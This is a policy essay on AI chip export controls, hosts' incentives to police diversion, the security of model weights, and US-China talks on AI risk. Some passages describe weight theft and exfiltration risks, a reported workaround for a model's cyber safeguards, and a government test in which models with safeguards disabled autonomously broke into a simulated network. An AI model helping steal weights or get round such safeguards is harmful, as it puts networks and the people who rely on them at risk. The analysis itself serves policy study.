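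In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or the equivalent, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It did not publish those requirements in detail, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. The Emirates passed on Swiss hand grenades in breach of its certificate, which is a reason for caution, but it later admitted Swiss inspectors. American companies are also due to operate data centres at the large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and they have a reason to report missing chips because they have their own export licences to protect.

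Without a comparable deal between governments, Megaspeed had imported nearly four times as many Nvidia GPUs as either Gulf company could buy under that approval. Until November 2026, Southeast Asian companies could get chips more easily than Gulf companies that had promised more.

### What cooperation earned

On 12 and 13 November 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, visited Washington, where the two governments agreed to keep discussing the Megaspeed case (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). On 16 November the United States announced the new licence requirement for five countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. Singapore had prosecuted people and Indonesia had carried out a raid at the FBI's request, yet both faced the same requirement as Malaysia, which had done less.

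According to a Semafor report cited in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026), Lutnick had repeatedly delayed requiring licences for Singapore and acted only once his department faced criticism. If so, the timing depended more on that criticism than on anything Singapore did. In Washington's defence, the rule addressed the risk of diversion, and chips can be diverted through a country even when its government cooperates sincerely.

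The official responses were polite but guarded. Teo said that Singapore wanted "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule, and a Thai vice minister promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centres. Malaysia asked Washington to clarify the licensing terms and the rule's effect on data centres that serve third parties (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). By 6 December Anwar was calling the restrictions "quite worrying" and saying they could affect tens of thousands of workers. He was also seeking a common position with Singapore and other Southeast Asian countries (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)).

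A reward gives a government a reason to cooperate only if cooperating makes the reward more likely. In the decision rule, B is the value of the chips multiplied by the difference between the chance of getting them with cooperation and the chance without it. In an invented example, chips are worth $10 billion to a host, policing them costs it $2 billion in effort and lost Chinese business, and it has no fear of its own, so H is zero:

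| Situation | Chance of chips if it cooperates | Chance if it does not | B | Is policing worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy access | 90% | 50% | $4 billion | Yes |
| Tighter access, conduct still counts | 60% | 20% | $4 billion | Yes |
| Tighter access, conduct hardly counts | 60% | 50% | $1 billion | No |

A stricter licence rule does not by itself remove the access motive, but it does if officials in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore conclude that licences depend on American politics or on where a buyer has its headquarters. The November rule encourages that conclusion because it exempts American companies from the new country licences whatever the host government does. It also sets no conditions for getting off the list, whereas the UN gave Somalia ten benchmarks.

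The rule is clearer about punishment. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that penalties could include import restrictions, further licence requirements and blacklisting (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A host country that gains little from cooperating could still lose a great deal by stopping.

The hosts' conduct since then fits this reading. Malaysia told operators at its 117 approved data centre projects not to host, rent computing power to, or do business with Megaspeed and six related companies, which the United States had blacklisted on 23 November. Malaysia probably gave up little by issuing that order, since operators that kept dealing with these companies would have risked their own chip supply. Johari also asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips, complaining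 that "we don't even know who are importing these chips". His complaint was reasonable, because the sellers' records are in the United States. But Malaysia could also require importers to register, which would be a better sign of real compliance.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government would not enforce American controls but did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them. He said it was working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). He also said Singapore had asked the United States for information and had not received all of it. The Dutch cabinet kept a similar distance from the Netherlands Overseas Trust. Singapore can tell Beijing that it has adopted no American restrictions, while American officials get some of the inspections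 they want.

### Trade or fear of AI

Data centres made up 43.9 per cent (95.8 billion ringgit) of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, compared with 0.4 per cent in 2021. After the Megaspeed revelations, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled. One said that no lender would finance a company once the United States began investigating it. American pressure thus affects Malaysian companies through their banks, even when the Malaysian government does nothing.

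These sums support the view that the hosts are protecting trade rather than guarding against dangerous AI. Their ministers justified the measures by citing jobs, investment and reputation. Singapore's government does worry about AI. At the event where she discussed the chip rule, Teo also spoke of shared responsibility for AI risks and a proposal with Norway and Finland on reporting safety incidents (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). But she did not present chip controls as a way to reduce those risks.

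A government worried about the misuse of AI would want to know what its data centres' customers were training, but Malaysia does not even require data centres to identify their customers. Its controls will probably cover what the US government asks about, mainly where the chips are and whether Chinese companies use them, and miss a dangerous project run by anyone else.

Trade can still be a lasting motive, as Japan's reforms after the Toshiba scandal suggest, but Japan also feared the Soviet Union. Malaysia has no such fear of China, and Anwar has refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing and producing chips in the country. If Chinese chips become good enough for Malaysian data centres, the threat of losing American ones will matter much less.

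## 2023 to 2026: who has an interest in guarding AI model weights

The Indonesian investigators who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary could see that the chips were gone. When someone steals model weights, nothing goes missing, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays where it was. Even a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

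Most controls on weapons work because a missile can be in only one place at a time:

| Control | With a missile or rifle | With model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection after delivery | Officials see whether the item is still there | The file is still there even if someone has copied it |
| Buyback | The seller no longer has the missile | The seller can keep a copy and sell it again |
| Tracing | A serial number leads to the last lawful holder | All copies are identical, so a leaked one doesn't show who leaked it |
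| Depot security | A theft loses part of the stock | One theft can give away the whole capability |

A developer could hide a slightly different pattern in each copy of a model it hands out, as a kind of serial number, but a thief might erase the pattern by training the model further.

Weights are easier to control than missiles or rifles in one respect, because an AI company can sell the use of a model without handing over its weights. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to the company's. Models sold this way are called closed-weight. Large models need a lot of computing power to run, so a thief without chips gains little from a stolen copy.

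Open-weight developers, which publish their weights for anyone to download, give up this advantage. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) writes that these developers lose control once they publish, but thinks export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints.

### Two American attempts

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited chip exports and also put the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations under export control. An H100 chip does about 990 trillion operations a second at full speed, so a company with 25,000 of them would pass the threshold after about 47 days. Sending such weights to any foreign destination required a licence, and BIS would presume that applications should be refused, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). The rule also reached some closed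 models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the rule's purpose as impeding American adversaries from developing advanced models, which is the denial motive.

Open weights were exempt. A company that wanted to send its weights privately to a partner in India would probably have been refused a licence, while a company that published similar weights for the whole world, including China, needed none. Free speech law may partly explain this odd gap in a rule meant to deny rivals a technology. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

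Washington stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, so the control on weights had almost no time to change what anyone did.

The second attempt was a letter to one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to the tracking site Digital Policy Alert.

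The department went much further than the 2025 rule by treating access to a model as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the question of whether a company has "exported" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply, even though the weights never leave the building.

Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Fear of cyberattacks is a self-protection motive, but the order restricted access by nationality. It would have let an American criminal keep his account while a Danish hospital lost its own. A denial motive would explain that better, but so would the department's use of export controls, which apply to foreigners.

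By December 2026 neither measure was in force. The November rule mainly covers chips and remote access, so there seems to be no general American licence requirement for weights, although the department could send another letter.

### How well laboratories guard their weights

Without a law, protection depends on what each company chooses to spend. RAND published the standard description of the problem in 2024, after an interim report in 2023. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop:

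1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Cybercrime gangs and insiders, such as a dishonest employee.
4. Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
5. The same agencies when the weights are a top priority.

OpenAI told VentureBeat around that time that it sold access to its most capable models through an API to keep the weights under control. Nevo said in the same article that models could plausibly matter a great deal to national security within two years.

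Laboratories are less open about which of the five levels they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker could only estimate the levels because nobody states them publicly. The speaker also said staff sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops and other hardware, though this was becoming less common. By 2026 specialists had drafted only a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for the highest level, and this suggests that the industry had not yet reached it.

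The available public statements describe methods. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. This slows theft because the files are large. A thief could copy a terabyte in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about 93 days at one megabit per second, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic said these protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Outsiders can seldom check such statements, as is also true of governments' reports on small arms.

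### Trade secrets

Companies have a selfish reason to guard weights they have spent heavily to produce, since a competitor with a copy could sell the same answers without paying for the training. They have the same motive to restrict the use of their models' answers, because a rival that collects enough of them can reproduce some of a model's abilities without its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on using their models' answers to train other models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026).

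A later RAND report describes another way that AI capabilities can leak. Companies can keep weights in a few secure places, but the know-how behind them is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A foreign laboratory that hires the right engineer and has enough chips may be able to train a similar model itself.

The commercial motive is probably too weak to bring companies up to the top two levels. If a gang stole the weights and put them on the internet, the company would lose customers. If a foreign intelligence agency quietly copied them for its own military, the company might lose few sales, and most of the damage would fall on the company's country. Companies therefore have less reason to pay for protection against states than their governments would like. However, a foreign agency might pass the weights to a company in its own country, which would restore the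 commercial motive.

### Denial and China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Reuters described the proposal as a way to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington, in a report AsiaOne carried as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, with the aim of stopping core technologies from leaving the country.

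The commerce ministry's spokesperson gave a different reason, telling Xinhua, the state news agency, that some of these technologies could be used to attack China's critical infrastructure and might endanger everyone if non-state actors got hold of them (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The draft would ban the export of AI that writes and mutates malicious code and require a licence for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

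The details support both explanations. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to sell access to it through an API. Publishing a restricted technology openly would qualify for almost automatic approval. If fear of criminals were the main motive, open publication would face the strictest test, because criminals can download whatever anyone else can. The ban on malicious code tools does fit that fear, but the rest of the draft looks more like an attempt to gain a say over where Chinese technology goes. The draft's reach is also narrow, and DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) names the leading models and AI agents as the targets.

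### Criminals with a strong model

Fear of criminals using AI models used to rest mostly on predictions. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded.

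The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to break into. But the institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a thief with the weights could do the same. Someone who has the weights also avoids the filters and account closures that a maker can impose on customers who use the model through its servers.

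A government that fears this has a reason to guard weights in any laboratory, whoever owns it. But guarding them helps much less if somebody else publishes a similar model. In an invented example, countries A and B each have a model that criminals could use for major attacks. The chance of losing the weights in a given year is 20 per cent for a careless laboratory and 2 per cent for a careful one. If criminals get either model, country A loses $10 billion.

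| What country B does | Chance of a leak if A is careless | Chance if A is careful | What care is worth to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards its weights well | 21.6% | 4.0% | $1.76 billion |
| Guards them badly | 36% | 21.6% | $1.44 billion |
| Publishes them | 100% | 100% | Nothing |

H in the decision rule therefore depends on what other countries do. Destroying a missile in Nicaragua removed one missile regardless of what Honduras did, but guarding the weights of the best closed model removes the danger only until an open model catches up.

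### Who gains from releasing weights

Open release brings customers and influence, which count toward L in the decision rule. Chinese developers have won over start-ups and research institutions around the world with cheap models that anyone can download and adapt, Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She thinks Beijing is making clear that it could stop the outflow but is not doing so now. Within a week of the draft, two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The commerce ministry has also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would make access to Chinese technology a reward.

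A developer can publish a model's weights and still limit some of the model's abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an article in The Next Web, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

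The model failed the test twice as often as it would have otherwise, so Moonshot gave something up. But its previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot kept about five sixths of the improvement. People who download the weights can also train the model further on the missing material.

No rule in force required the removal. The company said it wanted to limit misuse, and this may well be sincere, since the Chinese draft came out only a week before the release, too late to affect the training. The company may also have guessed what officials would soon ask, or wanted to reassure foreign customers. It probably lost little business, because few paying customers want help breaking into networks. Holding back a skill that customers wanted would be stronger evidence of restraint.

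### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

If the American and Chinese governments both fear criminals with strong models, each has a selfish reason to want the other to guard its models. American officials began to talk this way in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). On 20 September he proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

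Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. China confirmed both in almost the same words, but wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Stolen model weights would presumably count as an incident. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

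The November talks added little that anyone could check. Before them, Bessent said the dialogue would let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced models before release, though it included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

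So far the governments have only promised to talk and to warn each other, and neither has given up a model, a sale or a weapon.

Bessent's remarks after the summit also mix the fear of criminals with the rivalry with China, because he treats Chinese models as part of the danger. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead. A shared rule against publishing dangerous weights would also affect the two countries unequally, because American companies could go on selling access to closed models, while Chinese companies would lose much of what makes theirs popular.

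### Checks that would help a thief

A deal to guard weights would face a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Rivals in an arms race could both save a great deal by agreeing to stop, yet they seldom agree, which Coe and Vaynman blame on monitoring. Each side must see enough of the other's weapons to be sure that it isn't cheating, but the same information can help in a war because it may reveal other capabilities or targets, as the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix documents how this problem affected the superpowers' talks during the Cold War.

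Their argument fits into an inequality. Let *a* be the least openness that would assure the other side, and *s* the most that a state can safely allow. A verified deal is possible only if

a ≤ s

For old shoulder-fired missiles of the kind the United States and Russia agreed to destroy in 2005, *a* is small and *s* is large. An inspector can count them, and the count reveals little because the missiles are obsolete.

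For closed weights the inequality probably fails. Chinese inspectors would have to study an American laboratory's networks, guards and staff to be sure it was safe from thieves, and a Chinese spy would need the same information. Even a full inspection couldn't prove that nobody had already copied the weights, so *a* is very large. And *s* is close to zero, because the top two security levels exist mainly to keep out states like China.

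Inspectors would also struggle to tell dangerous weights from useful ones, because a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can find them for someone fixing the software. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that cooperation is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is deeply embedded in both.

Open weights are different because any government can download them and test whether the model can break into a network. The test reveals nothing that the publisher has not already released, so *a* is no obstacle. The United States and China could agree on a hacking test that every model must fail before its developer publishes the weights, and each could check the other's releases afterwards. A test after publication can show that someone broke the agreement, but nobody can withdraw the copies. The agreement would therefore hold only if each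 government valued it enough to restrain its companies before they published.

Guarding closed weights may not need inspectors. American companies already want to keep their weights from competitors, and the US government wants to keep them from the Chinese government. Security that stops China's intelligence agencies will stop most criminals too, so China would be safer from gangs with stolen American models even without an agreement. Likewise, the United States would be safer if Chinese companies guarded their closed models. Downs and colleagues would rightly point out that an agreement to do this would record what both sides already intended, but the security would still protect both countries.

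One reply to Coe and Vaynman is that governments often face another problem before monitoring. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two governments must first be willing to strike a deal in principle, and that each may hold out for better terms even when both would gain from agreeing. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), also leaves room for deals with little monitoring. According to New Books Network, it asks why rivals sometimes accept intrusive inspections and at other times settle for very little openness, and finds that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can open the way to agreement.

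The talks so far fit this reply better than the original theory. If monitoring were the main obstacle, the two governments should by now be discussing a shared test for published models, the one check that would reveal none of their secrets. They have announced only that they will compare testing methods. That suggests neither is ready to limit its own companies, although the dialogue is barely two months old and officials may be discussing more than they announce. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
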